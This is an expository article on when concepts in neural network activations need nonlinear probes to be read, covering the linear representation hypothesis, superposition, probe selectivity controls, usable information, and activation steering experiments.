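# Concepts that only a nonlinear probe can read: can they explain or steer a neural network?

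## What does it mean for a concept to need a nonlinear probe?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, a board position or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list, or vector, at one layer and one position in the input is called an *activation*. A language model has one activation per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A network that works on images or game boards has a grid of activations at each layer, one per location, called a *feature map*. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the activations stand for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

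Researchers usually look for a concept in a network with a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict the concept from the network's activations. A *concept* is a property that a person can name, such as the colour of a board square or the distance to an object. To train the probe, researchers freeze the network, run thousands of inputs through it, store the activations, and label each input with the concept's value. Control engineers call such a device an *observer*. A *linear probe* compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold, which divides the space of possible activations with one flat surface. A *nonlinear probe* can bend that surface, usually because it has a hidden layer, a row of intermediate units between input and output. A *convolutional probe* slides one set of filters over a feature map, so it reads neighbouring locations together. It is still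 linear if it has no hidden layer.

*Steering* means editing an activation, rather than reading it, while the network is running. The remaining layers, called the *downstream layers*, then turn the edited activation into behaviour. The simplest edit adds the same vector every time.

### Concepts as directions

Both practices lean on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. An early hint came from word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent single words: the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the difference between "man" and "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the general claim as

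$$h(x) \approx \sum_j z_j(x)\, w_j$$

The activation on input $x$ is a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present, or $h(x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\, w_j$ (the letters differ a little in the original), where $z_j(x)$ is the value of concept $j$ on that input and $w_j$ is its direction.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" is now very common and used rather loosely. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used it up to December 2025, 447 of them in that year. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept that a network uses, and several counterexamples already count against it. The weak form covers only some concepts, so it is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can answer a counterexample by saying that the hypothesis doesn't cover that concept.

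The hypothesis is also ambiguous in a way that matters more for probes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits it into two claims that people often treat as one. *Linear representation* is the formula above. *Linear accessibility* requires that a weighted sum of the activation's entries give back each $z_j$. A concept can satisfy the formula exactly while every linear probe for it fails.

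### Recoverable, used, steerable

Saying that a network "knows" or "represents" a concept because a probe succeeds conflates three claims that need separate evidence.

A concept is *recoverable* if some probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. It is *used* if its value in the activations affects the network's output, beyond the effect of anything correlated with it. It is *steerable* if someone can set it to a chosen value by editing activations, and the network's behaviour changes to match. For example, a probe may well be able to tell from the activations of a network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs whether a photograph was taken indoors. If the network would give the same answers with that information removed, the concept is recoverable but unused. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between the formation of a representation (the step from input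 to activation) and its use (the step from activation to output), and complain that the literature often conflates them.

Robotics has supplied the most exact vocabulary for reading and setting. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, study models that take camera images and a spoken-style instruction and produce robot movements. A "feature" in their sense is a measurable attribute of the output or of the robot's behaviour, for instance which object the robot picks up. They define two properties:

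- A feature is *observable* at a layer if there is a single map $f$, from an allowed class $\mathcal{F}$, that gives the feature's value from the activation on every input.
- A feature is *controllable* to a target set of values at a layer if there is a single map $g$, from an allowed class $\mathcal{G}$, such that replacing the activations with their image under $g$ brings the feature into the target set on every input.

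These are ideals. In practice, a fitted observer is right and a controller reaches its target some percentage of the time. Buurmeijer and colleagues treat a higher percentage as stronger evidence that the exact property holds.

Both definitions require the same map to work on every input, so a new map cannot be chosen for each case. They also need limits on the allowed maps to avoid being trivial. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function, a concept is observable whenever no two inputs with different concept values share an activation, because a lookup table could read it. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains every function, a controller can replace the activations with ones saved from another input on which the network behaved as desired. This works fully when the downstream layers have no other source of information. We would learn little about the network from either result. "Observable" and "controllable"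 are therefore always relative to the kinds of maps and edits allowed, and a concept "needs a nonlinear probe" if it is unobservable when $\mathcal{F}$ contains only linear maps but observable with some larger class.

There are at least five ways for that to come about, and they differ a good deal in what they imply about the network.

### The concept is a combination of two others

Suppose an activation has only two entries, $a$ and $b$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and all four combinations occur equally often. The concept is the product $ab$, which is $+1$ when the entries are equal and $-1$ when they differ.

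A linear probe fit by least squares uses the weights and constant that minimize the average squared difference between $w_a a + w_b b + c$ and $ab$. The best weight on $a$ depends on the average of $ab \cdot a$. Since $a^2 = 1$, this is the average of $b$, which is zero, so the weight is zero. The weight on $b$ is zero for the same reason, and the constant is also zero. The best linear probe therefore predicts zero for every input, which is no better than predicting $ab$ without using the activation.

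Applying a threshold to the linear score does slightly better, but it can't get all four points right. Over the two points where $ab = +1$, namely $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the weights cancel and the scores sum to $2c$. The scores at the two points where $ab = -1$ also sum to $2c$. If the first pair of scores were both above the threshold and the second pair both below it, the sums would differ. A threshold can therefore get at most three points right, for example by answering $+1$ only when $a + b$ exceeds 1. This is the XOR problem in other notation. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) uses it as the standard example of what a single threshold unit cannot compute but a network with one hidden layer can. Two hidden units are enough here. One outputs $a + b$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, the other does the same for $-(a+b)$, and their sum minus 1 is exactly $ab$.

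Whether a concept needs a nonlinear probe depends on the dataset as well as the geometry. If the combination $(-1,-1)$ never occurs, a line can separate the remaining three points, and a researcher with such a dataset would report that $ab$ is linearly readable. The probe would then misclassify any input with both entries negative.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) look for a class of probes that is finite-dimensional, so that it cannot fit arbitrary boundaries, and that stays the same class when one rotates, stretches or shifts the coordinates of the activation, since those coordinates are partly arbitrary. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree qualify. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 is enough for $ab$, because it allows the product of two linear readings, $\langle v_1, x\rangle \langle v_2, x\rangle$, and one can choose $v_1$ to read $a$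 and $v_2$ to read $b$. On a task about agreement between tokens in the Pythia family of language models, one such product improved on the AUROC of linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The gain is expected, because agreement between two signs is their product. Lee and Kondor stop at low degrees because a very expressive probe may owe its success to its own power rather than to the representation.

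Linear probes can sometimes read such combinations in real networks, because a real activation has hundreds or thousands of entries, and an earlier layer may already have computed $ab$ and given it a direction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts Marks's 2024 observation that models commonly have directions that read off the XOR of two concepts. In that paper's toy network, the XOR is linearly readable too, but only with larger weights than the plain concept needs, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights will tend to find the plain concept. The example with two entries shows that a concept can be present even when no linear probe can read it, but whether this is true of a given concept has to be tested at the layer in question.

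The same four points also show that whether a concept can be read is separate from whether it can be set. Suppose that the downstream layers act on the product. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains only edits that add one fixed vector, no edit sets $ab$ to $+1$ on every input, because $(1,-1)$ has to move up by 2 or left by 2, $(-1,1)$ has to move down by 2 or right by 2, and no single vector does both. If $\mathcal{G}$ instead contains all linear maps, the one that sends $(a,b)$ to $(a,a)$ sets the product to $+1$ every time. So with linear maps allowed for both reading and editing, $ab$ is controllable but unobservable. Buurmeijer and colleagues note, following control theory, that the two properties are independent, and this is about the smallest example.

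### The concept lies spread over several locations

In a network that plays a game on a grid with walls, one entry of the activation at each square might be 1 if the square holds a wall and 0 if it doesn't. A linear probe for the concept "this square is next to a wall" that reads only that square's activation has no direct information about the neighbouring squares. It can at best use correlations, such as walls tending to occur in rows.

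A linear probe can detect neighbouring walls if it also reads the surrounding squares. A three-by-three filter with weight 1 on the eight surrounding squares and weight 0 in the middle counts the neighbouring walls, and a threshold at one half turns the count into the right answer. This is still a linear probe, because it is a weighted sum and a threshold, but it reads nine vectors instead of one. If a paper reports that "a linear probe failed and a convolutional probe succeeded", the first thing to check is whether the convolutional probe had a hidden layer. If it had none, the result concerns where the information is and has no bearing on whether the code is linear.

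Some spatial concepts need a probe that takes the neighbourhood as input and also has something like a hidden layer. For example, "exactly one neighbouring wall" requires the count of neighbouring walls to be 1, and no single threshold on that count can separate 1 from both 0 and 2.

A modest drawback of the wider window is that it makes the probe more flexible. On a board of eight by eight squares with 32 numbers per square, a single-square probe has 32 weights and a three-by-three filter has 288. A linear probe that reads the whole feature map has 2,048 weights for each square it predicts, but it is still linear. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and read too coarse a summary. Buurmeijer and colleagues average the activations over all tokens before passing them to their observer, and say they assume that most of the relevant information survives. Averaging over locations preserves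 how much wall there is but may lose where it is.

### The concept lies on a curve or in a length

The days of the week are the best-known example of a concept that language models represent as a curve. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They grouped directions that pointed similar ways and found that the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the view that these models use the circles for calculations such as "two days after Monday".

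Their definition also distinguishes a single two-dimensional concept from two separate concepts. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for different dog breeds. The circle of days cannot be split in either way. A day's horizontal coordinate gives a lot of information about its vertical coordinate, so the two are not independent, and both are nonzero for most days.

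A concept laid out on a circle often doesn't need a nonlinear probe. If the seven days of the week sit at equal angles, about 51 degrees apart, on a circle of radius 1, a linear probe can detect Tuesday using the weighted sum that measures how far a point lies in Tuesday's direction. The sum is 1 for Tuesday, about 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the rest. The same method works for the other six days, so seven linear classifiers over the same two dimensions can tell all the days apart. A line can also separate the weekend, because its two days are adjacent. But no line can separate days that alternate with others around the circle, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because a line always leaves an unbroken run of days on each side. A single weighted sum also can't count the days from 0 to 6, because any such sum rises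 along one half of the circle and falls along the other. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and as nonlinear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

On the circle, the Tuesday classifier gives Tuesday a score of 1 and Wednesday 0.62. A threshold can separate the two, but Wednesday's score is far from 0. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that are only linearly *separable* from features that are linearly *represented*, where a weighted sum plus a constant gives nearly the correct value, 1 or 0, on every input. Represented features compose, so two hidden units can compute the "and" or "or" of two such features and pass it to the next layer. Features that are only separable do not compose in this way. A linear probe's success is therefore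 weaker evidence than it seems about how easily a later layer can use a concept.

A model may not use the stretches of a curve between the labelled points. Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, with late hours shifting a day towards the next one. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this with explicit clock times, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The hour of the day rotated the activation systematically, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", rotated it about as much. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while an edit of equal size along a direction off the circle shifted it by an hour or two. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate clusters arranged in a ring.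 A probe that reads "Tuesday, late evening" from the angle would be picking up a weak signal that the model does not appear to use.

The circular shape also doesn't show by itself that a model computes with it. Prieto and colleagues counted how often words appear together in chunks of Wikipedia text, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the counts for the month names. The months formed a circle even though no neural network was involved.

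Concepts encoded in magnitude are harder for linear probes to read. Lee and colleagues' counterexamples to the strong hypothesis include a recurrent network in which Csordás and colleagues found token positions arranged in concentric shells, like an onion. For a two-dimensional example, suppose a concept is "off" on a circle of radius 1 and "on" on a circle of radius 2, both centred on the origin. Any line with the whole outer circle on one side also has the inner circle on that side, so no line separates the two. The squared length $x^2 + y^2$, a polynomial of degree 2, does separate them. A linear probe fails here because the "on" points lie in every direction. If all the points lay along one ray from the origin, a linear probe could read their distance from it.

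### Many concepts share few dimensions

An activation in a large language model has a few thousand entries, but the model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. It can do so by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another, as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. This arrangement is called *superposition*, and it can make linear probes fail even when the concepts are stored exactly linearly.

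Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show how a concept can need a nonlinear probe. Concept 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$, concept 2 has $(0, 1)$ and concept 3 has $(0.5, 0.5)$. Each concept is on or off, at most two are on together, and the activation is the sum of the directions that are on. The seven possible activations are all different, so the activation determines which concepts are on. A linear probe can read concept 1, which is on exactly when the first entry is at least 1, but it can't read concept 3 in every case. When only concept 3 is on, the activation is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the midpoint between the activations for "only concept 1" and "only concept 2". A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the ends, so a probe that correctly scores both ends below its threshold also scores the midpoint below it, and wrongly reads concept 3 as off. No linear probe for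 concept 3 gets more than five of the seven cases right.

Garg and colleagues describe the general mechanism. Each concept has a representation vector $a_i$, by which the network writes it into the activation, and a linear probe for it has a probe vector $b_i$. The probe's reading is

$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j \,\langle b_i, a_j \rangle ,$$

so that every other active concept leaks into the reading to the extent that $b_i$ responds to its direction. A good probe vector responds to its own concept and ignores the rest. The representation vectors need not be at right angles to one another for that, and the direction that reads a concept best need not be the direction that writes it. For concept 3 above no good probe vector exists. Its direction is half the sum of the other two, so a probe that ignores both of them ignores it as well.

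Prieto and colleagues define the distinction formally. A decoder recovers a concept if it explains at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the concept's variance. Concepts are in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with some other's and some decoder can still recover them all. The superposition is *linear* if a linear decoder can do this and *nonlinear* if only a nonlinear decoder can. With the seven cases equally frequent, the best linear decoder explains two ninths of the variance of concept 3, about 22%. A nonlinear decoder that finds the smallest set of directions that add up to the activation explains all of it.

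A linear decoder needs more dimensions than a nonlinear one when only a few concepts are active at once. For $m$ concepts with at most $k$ active, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough if the decoder may be nonlinear. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ dimensions, and that $k^2 \log m$ suffices. The linear requirement therefore grows roughly with $k^2$ instead of $k$. Applying a bias and a simple nonlinear function after the weighted sum barely reduces it.

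*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) estimates that, for a million concepts with a hundred active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language-model activation has 4,096, which is more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. Both estimates come from formulas with all unknown constants set to one, so they only indicate a scale. The numbers of concepts are also assumptions, since nobody has counted the concepts in a language model.

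Their experiments show that the training data can hide the problem. In one set-up with three concepts in two dimensions, the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A linear probe for concept 1 fits these data well but fails on the missing pair, because its line is correct only for the part of activation space that the training data cover. In larger synthetic tests with up to 500 concepts, a linear probe reached 83% accuracy on unseen combinations, compared with 92% for a method that learns the concept directions and then solves a small sparse-recovery problem for each activation.

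The difference nearly disappears on a real language model. On eight text-classification tasks using activations from Gemma-2-2B, the sparse method averaged 95.8% and the plain linear probe 95.6%. Those tasks do not hold out any combination of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark does. The theory is solid and the demonstration on synthetic data is clear, but no one has measured how often concepts in real language models sit in nonlinear superposition. Such a concept would not be a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis in the sense of the formula $\sum_j z_j w_j$, because it fits the formula exactly even though a linear probe cannot read it.

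### The label cuts across what the network stores

Sometimes a concept needs a nonlinear probe only because of how the researcher labelled it. Suppose a network that plays a board game between black and white stores, for every occupied square, whether the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, which is the natural thing to know when choosing a move. A researcher instead labels the pieces by colour. A piece is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. With $\pm 1$ for each, colour is the product of "mine" and "black to move", as in the $ab$ example, so a linear probe fails and a two-layer probe succeeds. Something close to this happened with Othello, where *Emergent World Representations* (2022) needed a two-layer probe to read the board well, and later work read it linearly after relabelling the pieces as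 "mine" and "yours".

Labels with a middle category are a more ordinary source of the same problem. Suppose a robot's network stores the distance to a cup along one direction. A linear probe can detect "nearer than a metre" because that label needs only one threshold. "Between one and two metres" needs two, so the probe fails even though the network stores distance in a simple way.

Relabelling is therefore a sensible thing to try before concluding that a code is nonlinear. But a determined search will often find some redefinition of a concept that a linear probe can read, and then no experiment can count against the hypothesis that the concept is represented linearly. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation specify the model, the place in the model, the exact feature with its tolerance for error, and the data before anyone evaluates it. By that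 standard, "mine or yours" and "black or white" are two features, and showing that the first is linear at a given layer doesn't change the fact that the second isn't.

### What an explanation has to predict

Why a linear probe fails affects what we can say about the network, but even a probe that reads a concept perfectly, linear or not, doesn't show whether the network uses it. Saying "the network did this because the concept had that value" implies that a different value would have changed what the network did, in a way we can specify in advance. Lee and colleagues include this in their definition of use, which requires a stated intervention on the representation and a corresponding change in the output.

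Suppose the activation $(a, b)$ from earlier feeds into a final layer. In network A, this layer outputs the product $ab$. In network B, it outputs $a$, and $b$ is left over from some earlier computation. Changing $ab$ from $+1$ to $-1$ in network A flips the output, whether the change is made through $a$ or through $b$. Flipping both leaves the product and the output unchanged, so the product behaves as a cause should. In network B, changing the product has no definite effect, because flipping $a$ flips the output but flipping $b$ does not. Someone who explained B's outputs by the value of $ab$ would be wrong in half of these cases.

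A probe with one hidden layer reads $ab$ without error in both networks. Its output must be the same for both, because it uses only the activations, which are identical in the two networks on every input.

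## How much of what a nonlinear probe finds is the probe's own work?

The one-hidden-layer probe that reads $ab$ from an activation $(a, b)$ has to do the multiplication itself, because neither entry holds the product. A larger probe can compute much more. Suppose that the first layer of an image network only copies the pixels. A probe as large as a good image classifier, trained on that layer with enough labelled photographs, will detect dogs correctly even though the layer has done none of the work of recognizing them.

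### The information is almost always there

Information theory makes this worry precise. The entropy $H(T)$ of a concept $T$ is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. It is 1 bit for a yes-or-no concept with equally frequent answers. $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation $R$, and the difference between the two is the *mutual information*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

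A frozen network computes each layer's representation $R$ from the input $S$ alone. The *data-processing inequality* therefore implies that $R$ cannot contain more information about a concept $T$ than $S$ does, that is, $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.

Often a layer holds exactly as much information about a concept as the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show this for BERT, a language model that gives each word an activation depending on the whole sentence. They assume that two different sentences, or two positions in one sentence, never produce exactly the same activation. This is a mild assumption if one ignores the finite precision of computers, since even vectors drawn at random would practically never coincide. In principle, one can then recover the sentence from the activation, so the inequality becomes an equality.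 The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also covers a BERT with random weights. Some networks merge different inputs, for instance by averaging over locations, and these can lose information but can't gain any.

If "the network represents the concept" means only that its activations contain information about the concept, the claim is true for nearly every layer and nearly every concept that one can work out from the input.

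### Strongest probe or weakest probe?

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find. A probe $q$ assigns probabilities to the concept's values, and its average loss, the cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never below the true $H(T \mid R)$. Hence

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the concept. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so insisting on a simple probe just gives a worse estimate. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the concept or the probe has learned the task, because there is no difference in terms of information.

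The argument is valid, but together with the data-processing inequality it mostly shows that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure here. Pimentel and colleagues partly concede this, writing that in a certain sense probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all" and calling for a formal account of how easy information is to extract.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had started from the same fact, that a strong enough probe can learn any task from activations that lose nothing, and had drawn the opposite moral. They wanted probes that do well on the real concept and badly on an arbitrary one. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags such as "singular noun", using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task* they drew a random tag for each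 word in the vocabulary and attached it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. *Probe selectivity* is the difference

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
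|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones, so the extra 0.1 is weak evidence of a nonlinear code in ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removes much of the memorising and barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to constrain probes by randomly switching off units in training, did not reliably help.

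The results are harder to interpret when the nonlinear probe has a clear lead. A bilinear probe (the nearest thing to a linear one for pairs of words) reached 89.0% at predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. But the hidden-layer probe also reached 93.0% on random labels. These scores are consistent with ELMo storing some grammar nonlinearly, but also with the probe memorising more words.

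Low selectivity thus leaves the matter open, and high selectivity doesn't settle it either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as an indication that the representation encodes the property. But random labels measure how well a probe memorises, and a probe can also compute the property itself. Suppose the large probe is trained on the layer that copies pixels, with a random label for each photograph. It will score at chance on new photographs, because no rule connects a photograph with its label. When trained on the real labels, it still detects dogs accurately, so its selectivity is about as high as it can be, even though the layer holds only pixels.

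The control score also depends on the network. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the random tags fell sharply when the probes read an untrained model instead of a trained one. To predict Hewitt and Liang's random tags, a probe has to recognise words, which is easier from some activations than others. This can also differ between layers of the same network. Probes are more accurate on real tags with ELMo's first layer than with its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity is higher for the second (31.4 against 26.0), which suggests that part of the first layer's lead comes from how easily a probe can identify words there.

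A control is useful only if it preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" activations along a language model's written reasoning. Success rates differ by position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

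Pimentel and colleagues use a control that degrades the activation $R$ and leaves the labels $T$ unchanged. If $c(R)$ keeps only the identity of the word, the *gain* $I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$ is the information about the labels that context adds. For parts of speech, the estimated information in BERT's activations exceeded that in word identity in only five of eleven languages, because most words have one usual part of speech. For grammatical relations, it was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. In practice, the two camps differ less than their advice about probe size suggests.

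### Charging the probe for its work

Another approach allows a probe of any size but counts its size, or the data it needs, as a cost. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists Voita and Titov's 2020 work on description length among the main responses to Hewitt and Liang. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and the sender has to transmit the labels $t_1, \dots, t_n$ in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit a probe $q$ and then whatever the probe fails to predict:

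$$L = L(q) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 q(t_i \mid r_i)$$

$L(q)$ is the number of bits it takes to write down the probe. Alternatively, both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive. In this *online* code, $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i-1$ examples:

$$L_{\text{online}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 q_i(t_i \mid r_i)$$

The probe itself doesn't have to be sent, since the receiver can rebuild it, but a probe that needs many examples makes the labels take more bits to send because its early predictions are poor. Without activations, a thousand balanced yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits. With an idealised probe that guesses for its first 20 examples and is certain and correct afterwards, they take 20 bits. With one that guesses for 600 examples, they take 600 bits, although both probes end with perfect accuracy. Memorised random tags take many bits because the probe has to learn each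 word's tag separately.

Xu and colleagues' *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead limits who may do the predicting. For a class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, the information about $T$ that is usable in $R$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(T \mid R)\right]$$

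where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss in the class for predictors that ignore $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information.

In the $ab$ example, let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of linear probes, with their scores turned into probabilities by the logistic function. On the four equally frequent activations, the best such probe gives both answers a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the probes can have two hidden units, it is 1 bit. Suppose the network's next layer computes the product and stores it in its own entry. The information usable by a linear probe then rises from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. Usable information can grow through computation without violating the data-processing inequality, which only concerns readers with no limits on what they can compute. That growth is much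 closer to what people mean when they say that a network has "worked out" a concept.

The two camps therefore disagree about how large $\mathcal{V}$ should be. Pimentel and colleagues' advice follows if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, and Hewitt and Liang's follows if $\mathcal{V}$ is small. No theorem establishes which class is right, but for explaining behaviour the natural candidate is the class of functions that the downstream layers can compute.

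A recent proposal both limits the reader's computing time and charges for the length of the reader's program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to data $X$ within a time limit $T$ (here a number of steps, not a concept). The best one minimises program length plus expected loss:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

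The length of $P^*$, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that a bounded observer can learn from them. The expected loss of $P^*$, $H_T(X)$, is what remains random to that observer. Pseudorandom numbers show how this differs from ordinary entropy. A generator that stretches $k$ random bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits produces only $k$ bits of entropy. But if the generator is secure, its output has almost $n$ bits of randomness and next to no structure for any observer limited to polynomial time. Similarly, if a layer held a concept in encrypted form, it would contain all of the information about the concept, but a realistic probe could read none of it.

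Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity for choosing training data, but their conditional version, $S_T(Y \mid X)$, which is defined for predicting labels $Y$ from data $X$, also applies to probes. If predicting a concept takes a long program from the input but a short one from the activations, and both leave equally little unpredicted, the network has done a corresponding part of the work. Comparing program lengths alone is not enough, because random labels contain nothing to learn and so also have low epiplexity.

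Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate $S_T$ by training neural networks. One estimate is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. The online description length is the whole area under that curve, so epiplexity roughly splits it into what the probe had to learn and what it could never predict. Finzi and colleagues regard this estimate as heuristic. It is usually larger than the estimate from their more rigorous method, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

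### The same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network

A description length of 300 bits means little without a baseline, and the obvious baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the raw input. If a probe of the same design, with the same number of training examples, does as well on the raw input as on the activations, the network has contributed nothing that helps the probe. The layer that copies pixels fails this test. For a feature map, the comparison is fair only if the input probe gets the same window of the image or board that the activations are computed from.

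A better score on the activations shows that the probe couldn't have done everything by itself with the data it had, but not that the network learned anything. Suppose $(a, b)$ is the input to a layer of fifty units with random weights, each of which outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on the fifty outputs can almost certainly read $ab$ without error, though a linear probe on $a$ and $b$ fails. The random units respond nonlinearly in enough different ways that some weighted sum of their outputs fits $ab$. An untrained copy of the network also gives the probe this sort of help, so comparing the trained network with it separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. Hewitt and Liang credit this baseline to Zhang and Bowman (2018), who also found that limiting the probe's training examples is a good way to tell trained representations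 from random ones.

Random noise is a much weaker baseline, because it holds no trace of the input. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) points out that a language model attached to a frozen network may give fluent descriptions from its own knowledge, and calls this the attribution problem. Liu instead assigns each activation of a frozen video network to one of eight learned symbols, without using labels. The symbols' frequencies differed significantly between clips of different actions, and Liu infers that the structure must come from the video network. But these clips also differ in their pixels, so the same procedure might find such differences in the pixels or in an untrained network. A comparison with Gaussian noise can't rule that out.

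### A ladder of decoders

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) applied increasingly strong decoders to the same activations. He or she used twelve short tasks, such as naming a country's capital, forming a plural or giving an object's usual colour. Each task was run on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for a total of 72 task-model pairs.

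The weakest decoder is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step directly to an intermediate activation and has no trained parameters. The *tuned lens*, in the version here, first rescales and shifts each entry of the activation. The strongest decoder is a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units. A decoder succeeds if the right token is among its top ten guesses more than 10% of the time at its best layer. The nonlinear probe must also beat a copy trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. The logit lens succeeded on 61 of the 72 pairs, the tuned lens succeeded on one more, the nonlinear probe succeeded on another five, and no decoder succeeded on the last five.

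Nadaf also steered the models by taking the average activation for 15 correct demonstrations of a task, subtracting the average for 15 prompts without demonstrations, and adding a multiple of the difference at the final token. Steering worked in ten model-task pairs where the logit lens had failed (another table in the paper lists 14). On capitals in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88% and the lens at most 5.6%. The nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of the ten pairs. Its best result was on the first letters of words in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the logit lens got 8% and the probe got 91%, compared with 35% when the labels were shuffled.

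The colour task shows why the shuffled-label control is needed. On all six models, the nonlinear probe had the right colour in its top ten for 82 to 88% of the held-out cases, but the copy trained on shuffled labels scored 88 to 99%. The task has only about eight colours and the scoring allows ten guesses, so a probe that ignores the activation and always lists the colours will get nearly everything right. Nadaf rightly discards all six results.

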